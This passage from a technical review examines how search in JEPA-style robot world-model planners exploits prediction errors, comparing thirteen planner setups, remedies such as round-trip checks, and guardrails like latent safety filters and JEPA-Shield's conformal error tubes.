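The tester runs one search with the planner's usual settings and saves the plan that CEM would return after each round. The simulator then executes every saved plan from the same starting state. For each round, the tester records whether the plan reached the goal, its predicted cost, and its true cost, computed by applying the same cost function to the simulator's final image. More search is helping if both costs fall together, but if the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises, the search is selecting plans because of the model's prediction errors. The tester also needs the success rate because a distance between embeddings can be misleading even when it is computed from a real image.

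Tian and colleagues summarise the outcome in one number:

$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved at some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved at some round}}$$

If a planner solves 40 of 50 problems at some point and its final plans fail on 10 of those, the rate is 25%. Problems it never solves don't count. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier confidently mislabels them. A plan is adversarial in this sense if the model wrongly predicts that it reaches the goal.

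The rate needs careful reading because a problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans succeeded, even by luck. A planner that only barely succeeds or fails on many problems will keep gaining and losing them. The success curve shows whether it loses more problems than it gains.

### Results for thirteen planners

Tian and colleagues first tested DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom. They used the released models and CEM planner, which draws 300 samples in each of 30 rounds, keeps the best 30, and returns their average.

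On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search was extended to 60, although the predicted cost fell throughout. The success rate dropped much less on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. Over 30 rounds the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, so nobody could tell from the model's own score that the plans were getting worse.

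They then ran the test on other tasks, on JEPA-WM, and with MPPI, the sampling planner that PLDM uses. The table gives each adversarial rate and, in brackets, how many of the solved problems the final plan no longer solved.

| Task | World model | Rate with CEM | Rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
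| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Seven of the thirteen combinations no longer solve 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, as the critics predicted. The other six lose at most 8%, which fits LeCun's expectation of little change. The result depends on the task as well as the model and planner, since DINO-WM with CEM loses half its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze, where a ball has to get through a maze.

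Some of the losses are turnover, meaning that the set of solved problems changes from round to round. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round but only about 83 in its best round, so no stopping point would have kept them all. On Cube, the adversarial rate was 16%, but the success rate fell only 4 points from its peak because later rounds also solved problems that had been unsolved in earlier ones. The fall on Wall, from about 83 problems to 58, is too large for turnover to explain.

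A natural safeguard would be to detect bad plans before the robot carries them out. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on plans for problems that CEM had already solved, where some plans still worked and others no longer did. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A novelty score based on the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Counting the actions larger than any in the training data also reached 0.63 on Wall.

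Novelty scores fail here because the search selects for predictions that look like the goal, and a goal looks like ordinary data. In 95% of failing plans on Cube, and all but one on Wall, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image is. LeCun wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are. Novelty scores are a crude version of that idea. A trained estimate might do better, but it would have to recognise failing plans whose predictions look normal in the model's embedding space.

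### The mislabelled data behind the Wall result

Wall has the highest adversarial rates, which Tian and colleagues traced to a mistake in the released data. DINO-WM predicts both the agent's position and the embedding of the next image, and the planner's cost function uses both. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions.

The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action moves the position half as far as it really does. Suppose the goal is 10 units away. Actions that add up to 5 would get the dot there, but the model would predict that they get it only halfway, so the planner can lower the predicted cost by choosing actions that are too large. The dot then overshoots or runs into the wall. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same mistake.

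Correcting the labels removed most of the problem. After fine-tuning on positions corrected with the simulator, the final plan's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on positions read from the images worked about as well, with a success rate of 0.85 and an adversarial rate of 3%. On a set of 50 problems, further training on the original labels reached a success rate of only 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the corrected labels, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

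This supports LeCun's claim that such failures are debuggable. Engineers found and fixed a specific cause, and the search stopped exploiting it. But finding the fault required executing the plans and comparing the results with the predictions, because the model had passed the usual check of prediction error on held-out data. With a real robot, the mistake might be a camera mounted a few degrees off, and there may be no simulator to check the data against.

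The labelling error also limits what we can conclude from the Wall result about JEPA planners in general, because the most dramatic curve comes from a model that had learned something false. No such explanation has been found so far for LeWM's 47% on Reacher and 16% on Cube, so they are probably a better guide to the effects of ordinary prediction errors.

A small finding on TwoRoom supports this. The released LeWM checkpoint had outdated values in its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network. Re-estimating those values made the model much more accurate on recorded data, cutting the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the model was no harder to exploit, as CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly from 7% to 10%.

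### What replanning hides

The usual benchmark makes the decline on Wall easy to miss. It stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent look again and replan. Under these rules, CEM solves 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% in total after its second. A table that lists only the 88% doesn't show that a longer search would have made the first plan worse.

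That is a reasonable way to score a navigation task, but not the hot plate task, because a second plan can't undo a burn. Someone testing guardrails should report the first plan separately and run the search well past its normal stopping point to see what more search does.

Replanning also lets the robot detect its own mistakes with little extra computation. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost LeWM predicted just before the robot acted with the cost it computed from the result. LeWM failed in 52 of 150 Cube episodes, and in 35 of those failures the cost had jumped more than fivefold, so the plan had looked good until the robot tried it. Some increase is normal because the first value comes from the end of one search and the second from the start of the next. The researchers also chose the fivefold threshold after looking at some of LeWM's results.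 The method doesn't need access to the true state, so it would work on a real robot, but like replanning itself, it reacts only after the move.

Their own model, SALT, had these jumps in only 2% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for LeWM. In SALT, the next embedding depends on the current one through a fixed matrix for each action, so an early error grows in a regular way over later predictions. They also trained it to predict five steps ahead, with each prediction building on the last. Its single-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times LeWM's on every task, but its average success rate was 92.7%, 10 points higher than LeWM's. For a planner, how errors build up over a plan can matter more than their size at each step.

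### Is CEM less exploitable than gradient search?

Some researchers have considered CEM fairly safe from this problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tracked predicted and true costs on 50 PointMaze problems. With gradient descent, the predicted cost fell while the true cost didn't improve, so the gap kept growing. With CEM there was almost no gap, and the paper concludes that CEM "appears more robust to model error". According to Tian and colleagues, Terver's study of JEPA-WM takes a similar view.

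A plausible reason is that gradient descent follows the model's errors wherever they slope downhill, including into narrow dips that random samples would almost always miss. CEM also averages its best samples, so the resulting plan can't sit in a dip that only one of them found.

The later evidence confirms the PointMaze result but not the general claim. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, but found many on Wall and Reacher. Predicting that an action moves the dot half as far as it does creates a broad slope in predicted cost rather than a narrow dip, and CEM finds broad slopes easily. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows a milder example from PushT with LeWM. CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's own actions, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the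 expert's largest. This was a single search chosen to illustrate the problem, and CEM's rate on this task was only 8%.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second pair of curves, for gradient search. The experiment used H-JEPA, a planner with three levels, to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, and executed its plans from 720 saved states. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 steps of gradient descent. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. The gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The extra search did little harm here, but it made the plans look better without improving them.

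Another test measured whether the model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 states, the model ranked eight plans from eight separate gradient searches. The correlation between its ranking and the true ranking was −0.03, and it picked the best plan 12% of the time, about the same as the 12.5% expected from guessing. For eight plans taken from recorded movements, the correlation was 0.41 and it picked the best plan 27% of the time. So the model's ability to compare plans that resemble its training data doesn't carry over to plans that its own search has optimised. A tester who checks the model's rankings only on recorded movements will overestimate how well it ranks the plans the robot will carry out.

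### When more search helps

The opposite problem is a search that is too short, so the planner never samples a good plan that would have scored best. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two problems by having the model score a plan known to work. If that plan scores better than everything CEM tried, the search failed. If one of CEM's failing plans scores better, the scoring failed, and more search is unlikely to help.

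On PushT, DINO-WM failed 34 of 96 official test problems, and in 29 of those failures it predicted a lower cost for the known solution than for its own plan. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors, it failed 67 of 112, and the known solution never had the lower predicted cost in those failures. The cost function worked well on real Metaworld outcomes, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but on predicted outcomes its AUROC was 0.54. When CEM's lowest-cost plan failed, its true cost was typically 2.3 times the predicted cost.

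They then made the search four times larger, after writing down what they expected. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the results stayed about the same. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could be chance. The larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the tasks where it fell more didn't tend to have a lower true cost.

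On Wall, Jia and colleagues found that 19 of 25 failures were search failures, while Tian and colleagues found plans that exploit the model. The two groups used different sets of problems, but both findings can also be true of the same plan. Tian and colleagues compared the final plan with an earlier plan from the same search, while Jia and colleagues compared it with the best route through the door. A final plan can have a lower predicted cost than a working plan from round 10 but a higher one than a perfect route that CEM never sampled. Running the same search for longer therefore may not fix a search failure.

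Jia and colleagues tested whether the quality of the model determines which failure occurs. They kept PushT and the planner fixed and stored the predictor's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, which makes its predictions cruder. Scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM made the same shift only at 4 bits. These results support the view that better world models make search safer, at least for reaching goals. They also mean that a tester can't assume a result for one model holds for another, even on the same task.

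### Remedies

Tian and colleagues compared several ways to keep CEM from exploiting the model. The table gives the success rate of the final plan, without replanning.

| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (300 samples, 30 rounds) | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Stop early, at a round chosen on other problems | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
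| Three times as many samples | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Twice as many rounds | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Round-trip check, twice as many rounds | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The simplest fix is clipping, which limits the size of actions. It lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. Most of the actions there were ordinary on their own, but the model mispredicted the outcome of the sequence. V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on the size of each move works the same way, so it probably has the same weakness.

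An ensemble is a group of separately trained predictors, and the planner avoids plans on which they disagree. On Wall, this helped more than clipping did. The ensemble may have stopped at 0.61 because predictors that learn from the same wrong labels tend to agree on the wrong answer.

The round-trip check starts from the fact that a plan includes its actions. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what the robot must have done to get from one to the other. If its estimate differs from the planned actions, the prediction and the plan don't fit together, and the planner adds a penalty:

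$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the small network, *H* is the number of predictions in the plan, and *s(a_t)* is the sum of the five actions between one prediction and the next. If those actions add up to 10 and the network estimates 6 from the predicted states, that block adds (10 − 6)² = 16 to the total. The check uses the sum of the actions because many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place. On TwoRoom, a network could recover this sum almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96, but it predicted the separate actions no better than guessing their average would. The check rescales the weight λ in every round so that the penalty matters about as much as the predicted cost.

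With the check, the adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%, without anyone correcting the labels. In round 20, 80% of a difference in cost was real, up from 44% without the check. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall, and LeWM with replanning improved from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Reacher, where an action's effect depends on how the arm is already moving, the gain was only 4 points, from 0.37 to 0.41. The check did not reliably help planners that rarely lost problems, and JEPA-WM on PushT dropped from 0.67 to 0.52.

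However, the last row of the table shows that success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. The small network is also a learned model, and a long enough search can find plans that satisfy both it and the predictor but still fail.

Another approach is to retrain the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* tested two ways of doing this for gradient search with DINO-WM. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, makes small changes to the recorded actions and embeddings that increase the prediction error most, then trains the predictor to get these cases right too. With replanning, gradient search then reached 98% on PointMaze, 96% on Wall and 76% on Reacher, compared with 92%, 82% and 66% for CEM on the original model. The second runs the planner's own plans in the simulator and trains on the actual outcomes. This changed nothing on PushT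 and Wall. On PointMaze it raised success from 68% to 88% but didn't close the gap between predicted and true cost.

That second result is relevant to the repair experiment that would test LeCun's view against Byrnes's. Training on the failures that the search had found didn't stop it from finding others, as Byrnes would expect, but correcting the Wall labels did, as LeCun would expect. This may be because the wrong labels were a systematic mistake with a single cause, which engineers should find much easier to repair than the many small errors that gradient search exploits.

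Other remedies keep the search close to the training data. CriticJEPA trains a network to propose plans like the recorded ones and uses the world model mainly to choose among them. In the maze, this raised success from 67.6% to 78.7%, and to 89.1% when each proposal was also refined by five steps of gradient descent, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal. In a separate comparison on one model, two steps did better than five, ten or twenty. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the planner samples, so that a random draw decodes into a movement like those in the data. Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. The paper proves a limit on the model's extra error for the planner's first samples, but the limit no longer applies once CEM starts to narrow its search, which is when the problem on Wall began.

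Pham and Bera instead add a second check on whether a plan reaches the goal. A decoder estimates physical quantities from the predicted embedding, and a plan scores well only if these also match the goal. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but they also changed the starting plans and the search method, so the gain can't all be attributed to the check.

When a model's scores are bad enough, ignoring them can work better than using them. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded movements whose start and end best matched the robot's position and its goal. Averaging these movements without using the model solved 127 tasks, while letting the model choose one solved at most 87. But averaging needs many recordings of similar tasks, and it solved only 3 of 64 on Wall, where it mixes different routes through the door.

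### What is known about V-JEPA 2-AC

Nobody appears to have published V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate after each round of search. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who ran the model with its official planner in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, on 90 short tasks taken from recordings of a robot picking up a bottle. It solved 80, and all 10 failures were scoring failures. On a separate set of tasks, its cost function separated successes from failures almost perfectly when applied to real outcomes (AUROC 0.97), but did worse than guessing when applied to predicted outcomes (AUROC 0.38).

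So V-JEPA 2-AC can identify a good result when shown one but, in this kitchen, can't reliably predict which plan will produce it. Under these conditions, more search should mainly select plans that score well because of prediction errors. The evidence is thin, however, because a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90 tasks, and only 9 required the bottle to move more than a centimetre. The predictor was also trained on video of a real arm, so the simulated images may account for some of its errors.

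The missing experiment would take little computing time. V-JEPA 2-AC normally searches for 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds in the timing comparison with Cosmos. DINO-WM's plans on Wall were still improving after 10 rounds, so the tester should continue to 60, which would take about 96 seconds. Fifty problems would take 80 minutes on one graphics card, plus 3,000 short simulator runs. The goals should require the arm to move an object several centimetres, so that an arm that stays still fails.

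Even a clear decline would show only that the robot misses its goals more often, which isn't necessarily harmful. A plan can miss the cup without going near the hot plate. These experiments measured only how often plans reached their goals, mostly in simple simulated tasks and with small models. LeWM's predictor has about 12 million parameters, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC's. To find out whether more search also produces plans that exploit errors in a guardrail, the tester has to repeat the sweep with a guardrail in place.

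## Checking whether the guardrail holds under search

When the tester repeats the sweep over search budgets with a guardrail in place, the key measure is how often a plan that the model rates safe is unsafe in the simulator.

### Setting up the experiment

A good first test is LeWM on Cube, with a forbidden square of table between the cube and its target and a safe path around it. The planner draws 300 samples in each of 60 rounds, and the tester again saves the plan from every round. A second set of searches, with 1,200 samples per round, shows whether it matters how the planner distributes extra samples across rounds.

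The tester runs these searches from the same 200 starting states with no guardrail, with penalties of several weights, with a hard constraint, with the same constraint plus a safety margin, and with a filter that checks only the finished plan. All the guardrails use clearance values from the same probe, so any difference between them comes from the form of the guardrail. As a control, the tester also runs searches with a hard constraint on the true clearance from the simulator, which should produce no violations. This control uses only a few starting states because every candidate needs its own simulation.

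The constraint should apply at every predicted step. The planner in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* instead limits a plan's total predicted cost, including a learned estimate of the cost after its last step. If that limit is above zero, a plan can violate the constraint briefly and still pass. Wang and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost restricts only the average, so a planner can meet it even if a few runs end in severe violations.

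The simulator carries out each saved plan without replanning, and the tester records whether the model predicted a violation and whether one happened. The main result is

$$\text{false-safe rate}=\frac{\text{plans rated safe that break the rule}}{\text{plans rated safe}}$$

The total number of violations can mislead because it depends partly on how often the robot acts instead of stopping. Suppose that after 3 rounds the planner has found a plan rated safe from 100 of the 200 starting states, and 5 of those plans break the rule. After 30 rounds it has found one from 180 states, and 18 break the rule. At the original false-safe rate of 5%, 180 plans would have produced 9 violations, so 4 of the 13 extra violations come from the robot acting more often. The other 9 come from the false-safe rate rising to 10%.

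That rise might come from the routes being shorter rather than from the search selecting errors. A longer search finds shorter routes, which pass closer to the square, where a small error is enough to cause a violation. The tester should therefore compare the chosen plans with randomly drawn ones whose predicted paths come equally close to the square.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a different statistic, the false-negative rate, which is the share of actual collisions that the model failed to predict. If 20 of 100 plans collide and the model misses 2 of them, with no false alarms, the false-negative rate is 10%, but the false-safe rate is 2 of the 82 plans predicted to be safe, or 2.4%. Both rates are worth reporting because a low false-safe rate may just mean that few plans were dangerous.

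### What each side should expect

LeCun's side should expect a low false-safe rate that stays flat as the search budget grows. When the guardrail is a penalty, total violations may even fall, because a longer search is more likely to find the detour. The critics should expect the false-safe rate to rise, most clearly under a hard constraint. That constraint removes every plan the model predicts will cross the guardrail, so the only shortcuts left are those it wrongly predicts are safe.

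A safety margin should delay the rise. The formula that Jia and colleagues used for the best of *N* candidates gives a rough idea of how long. If the probe's errors follow independent bell curves with standard deviation σ, the largest of *N* errors reaches a margin *m* when

$$N\approx e^{m^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A margin of 3σ holds for about 90 candidates, 4σ for about 3,000 and 5σ for about 270,000. This favours LeCun's position, because widening the margin by a quarter, from 4σ to 5σ, allows 90 times as much search. But the formula assumes that large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. If a model was trained on few examples of hot plates and is occasionally wrong by 10σ, a margin wide enough to cover that error might leave the robot no room to work. The experiment would show whether real models' errors follow the bell curve or are occasionally this large.

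### The closest published result

Nobody appears to have published this curve for a JEPA planner that works from camera images. Samuel Younger's *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* comes closest. In its Safety Gymnasium tests, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among forbidden zones, and an episode ends at the first violation. The harder of the two tasks, PointGoal2, also forbids touching any of ten vases. The world model is a small JEPA that receives the distances to hazards from lidar, so it doesn't have to recognise the hazards in an image.

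The guardrail is a network that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard from the embedding. The planner subtracts a buffer from this distance and allows what remains to shrink by at most 5% per step. For example, a robot 40 centimetres outside the buffer must be at least 38 centimetres outside it after the next step. MPPI and CEM rank action sequences that break this rule below those that keep it. If every sequence breaks it, the robot carries out the one that breaks it least.

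Younger compared the sampling planners with successive convexification, which uses the constraint to direct the search. It starts from a sampled plan, replaces the model and the guardrail with linear approximations near that plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats around the solution. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes with successive convexification ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each sampling planner. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger included all six of his world models.

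The sampling planners also ran at two budgets, 512 and 65,536 sequences in each of six rounds. On the easier task, PointGoal1, the larger budget raised the violation rate from 18% to 26% with CEM but only from 23% to 24% with MPPI. On PointGoal2, it made little difference. The rise for CEM is about 9 more failures in 120 episodes, which could be chance.

Younger also counted violations without warning, where the model had rated every plan in the preceding 10 steps safe. This count is closer to the false-safe rate. The two sampling planners had 11 of these violations in 1,440 episodes at the small budget and 20 at the large one. The critics predict an increase, but so few cases are weak evidence for it. A large increase was unlikely anyway, because by the bell-curve formula, going from 3,072 to 393,216 candidates raises the largest error only from 4σ to about 5σ.

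Most of the violations instead happened because the planner had no fallback when it couldn't find a safe plan. With each planner, 93% to 98% of them came after the model had flagged the plan as breaking the rule. The guardrail was still a good monitor, since a violation followed about one in 30 flagged plans but only one in 2,000 plans rated safe.

A wider buffer didn't always help. On PointGoal2, the convexification planner's violation rate fell from 37% without a buffer to 13% with a buffer of 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at 50 centimetres. With the 50-centimetre buffer, the planner often found no acceptable plan nearby but still had to move.

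### Latent safety filters

A robot can be outside a forbidden zone but already moving too fast to avoid it. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may not detect this until every plan is unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that looks for the point at which failure becomes unavoidable and takes over before the robot reaches it.

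The filter starts with a learned failure set. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give a negative number for any embedding that shows a failure. A value function *V* then extends this judgement to the future:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here *f* is the predictor. *V* is the lowest safety reading the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure.

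Suppose the arm is carrying the mug toward the hot plate and the current reading is 3. If the arm brakes, it stops at a reading of 1. If it continues, the reading drops to 0.5, and the arm is then moving too fast to stop before it touches the plate, where the reading is −1. The classifier alone would rate the 0.5 state as safe, but the value of that state is min(0.5, −1) = −1. The value of the current state is min(3, max(1, −1)) = 1, which the arm can achieve only by braking.

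The last part is a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. Before each action, the filter predicts the next embedding and computes its value. The robot carries out the proposed action if the value is above a small threshold, and the fallback action otherwise. Nakamura and colleagues trained the value function and the fallback policy on imagined movements inside the world model, so the robot didn't have to cause more real failures to learn them.

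In simulation, a robot had to pick up a block that stood between two others without knocking them over. The filter lowered the violation rate from 36% to 20% over 50 trials, and the robot completed the task in every trial without a violation. In one recorded sequence, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28. A later test used a filter built on DINO-WM on a real Franka arm as it lifted an open bag of sweets. A deliberately bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet.

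These results show that a learned fallback helps, but errors remain in the classifier, the predictor and the value function. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed value function would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. The test was also easier than one with a CEM planner would be, because the proposed actions came from trained policies and a human operator, none of which was searching for actions that the filter would misjudge. A planner that searches again after every rejection would, in effect, be searching for such actions.

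Such a filter normally has a fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, much as V-JEPA 2-AC receives a picture of its goal. The filter avoids states whose embeddings are too similar to the picture's, using a threshold set by conformal calibration. Comparing the world model's raw embeddings worked poorly. In a simulated driving task, it separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.755, compared with 0.942 when an extra network learned from labelled positions which similarities matter. A guardrail for V-JEPA 2-AC that only measured embedding distance to a picture of a burnt hand would probably have the same problem.

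### How JEPA-Shield works

*JEPA-Shield* checks plans during the search as well as at the end, and includes a fallback and an explicit allowance for error. It uses LeWM with the encoder and predictor frozen, makes predictions in embedding space, and evaluates the rules in physical space.

A motion predictor turns the predicted embeddings and planned actions into the vehicle's future positions and headings. A second network marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image, and its training penalised missed hazards more heavily than false alarms. The shield then uses geometry to check whether the vehicle's outline would overlap an unsafe area. It checks all plans against a single hazard map, so it assumes that the hazards don't move.

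The predicted positions contain errors, so the shield surrounds each one with a region of possible true positions. Together these regions form a tube around the path. Its width comes from 1,000 held-out recordings, each of which receives the score

$$R=\max_{h,d}\frac{\text{error in coordinate } d \text{ at step } h}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

where σ is the largest error in that coordinate at that step in the training data. Suppose σ for position is 5 centimetres after one second and 20 after four. A recording with errors of 3 and 16 centimetres scores the larger of 0.6 and 0.8. The shield sorts the 1,000 scores and takes the 951st smallest as its limit. If this is 0.9, the tube allows for 4.5 centimetres of error after one second and 18 after four. Because each score is the worst error in the whole recording, the resulting 95% applies to the whole path at once and not to each step separately.

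The tube matters most for a tractor with a trailer, because a small error in the angle between them moves the back of the trailer a long way. The shield may therefore reject a path that looks almost straight and clear.

The shield also requires a safe way to stop. It takes the first action of a plan, adds a stopping manoeuvre, and checks that the tube around the combined path stays clear until the vehicle is at rest. It then repeats the check with the first two actions followed by a stop, and so on until a check fails, and keeps the longest version that passed. If even the first action fails, the vehicle follows the stopping manoeuvre that passed the check earlier.

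The planner applies this check to every candidate. For the tractor-trailer, it draws 640 candidates in each of 6 rounds, or 3,840 in all. It then takes their weighted average and checks that too. The vehicle drives for 0.2 seconds, and the planner starts again.

### What the shield achieved

The following table gives the results for parking in VParkBench, with 96 trials per setting.

| Version | Success, car | Success, tractor-trailer | Success, reconstructed car park | Unsafe trials, tractor-trailer |
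|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with a clearance probe and a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 41.7% |
| Physical predictions, no shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| Shield without the error tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% | Some |
| Full shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | 0% |

The full shield had no violations in any of the 288 trials, although a small true violation rate could produce the same result. It also parked more often than every other version, so it didn't avoid violations by staying still. On the tractor-trailer task, the shield without the tube still had some violations, which suggests that the tube's allowance for error matters as well as the fallback.

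Of these versions, the probe with a penalty is closest to what LeCun's slides describe. Its planner added a large penalty to any path with a negative predicted clearance, but 36.5% of its car trials and 41.7% of its tractor-trailer trials were still unsafe. These results don't show that the penalty itself caused the failures, because this version also predicted clearance directly instead of computing it from positions.

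The comparison covers half of the central experiment by varying the form of the guardrail on a JEPA planner that works from images. The form makes a large difference, but each setting has one fixed search budget, so the results don't show whether the violation rate would have stayed at zero with 100 times as many candidates.

### What the calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration requires exchangeability, but not any knowledge of how the errors arise. If the next plan is one more draw from the process that produced the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

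*JEPA-Shield* was calibrated on runs that followed actions recorded from experts and controllers, but it checks plans that come from a search. The paper states that the guarantee does not cover all candidates simultaneously, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires that plan to be exchangeable with the calibration runs too. Even if all 3,840 candidates resembled the recordings, about 192 of them would leave their tubes. A planner that prefers short paths might favour those whose errors hide an obstacle, so the chosen plan could leave its tube much more often than the 5% expected of a candidate drawn at random.

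A tester can measure this by running the planner's final plans in the simulator and counting how many leave their tubes. If the share stays close to 5% at every search budget, the search is not breaking the assumption in practice. If it rises to 20% as the budget grows, the guarantee has failed, even if none of those plans has hit anything.

The 5% also applies to a single plan that the vehicle follows without replanning. One tractor-trailer manoeuvre in the paper took 25.4 seconds, and the vehicle drove only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan, so the manoeuvre used 127 plans. Adding up 127 risks of 5% gives more than 100%, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the risk of the whole manoeuvre. The observed record is far better than the theorem guarantees, probably because prediction errors are smallest in the first 0.2 seconds of a plan and most paths outside their tubes don't hit anything.

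Finally, the calibration covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of unsafe areas. If the second network fails to mark a hazard, the shield can miss it even when the tube is valid.

### Calibrating on the planner's own plans

To satisfy exchangeability, engineers can run the planner in 1,000 new simulated scenes, carry out the plan it returns in each, and set the margin from the resulting prediction errors. If the search tends to select plans with large errors, those errors will appear in the calibration data and widen the margin.

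The margin influences the search. With a wider tube, the planner chooses different plans with different errors, so the calibration no longer matches. To avoid this, engineers can fix the margin used inside the search, calibrate a second margin on the plans this search returns, and use the second margin only in a final check. If a plan fails the check, the robot stops instead of searching again. The plans are then generated by the same procedure as during calibration, so the 5% limit applies to them.

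The limit covers the chance that a plan passes the check and also leaves its tube. The false-safe rate, which is the share of passing plans that leave their tubes, can be higher. If only 10% of plans pass and half of those leave their tubes, the 5% limit still holds, because those failures make up 5% of all plans. A tester therefore has to count violations among the plans that pass.

The calibration is also valid only for the search budget and kind of scene it was done with. Engineers have to repeat it if they double the number of samples, retrain the predictor or move the robot to a different kitchen. Repeating it on a real robot means carrying out hundreds of plans that may be unsafe, so the engineers would need a harmless stand-in for the hazard, such as a cold plate.

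### Adjusting the margin while the robot moves

The margin can also be widened when the world model starts to make mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added this to a latent safety filter. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the new camera image, and uses recent distances to set a radius of plausible error. It then searches within that radius of the next predicted embedding for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that worst case.

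The radius depends on a target α, the share of steps on which the error may exceed it. The filter starts with α₁ = α and updates the working level after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where err is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. A lower level means a wider radius. With the published settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss.

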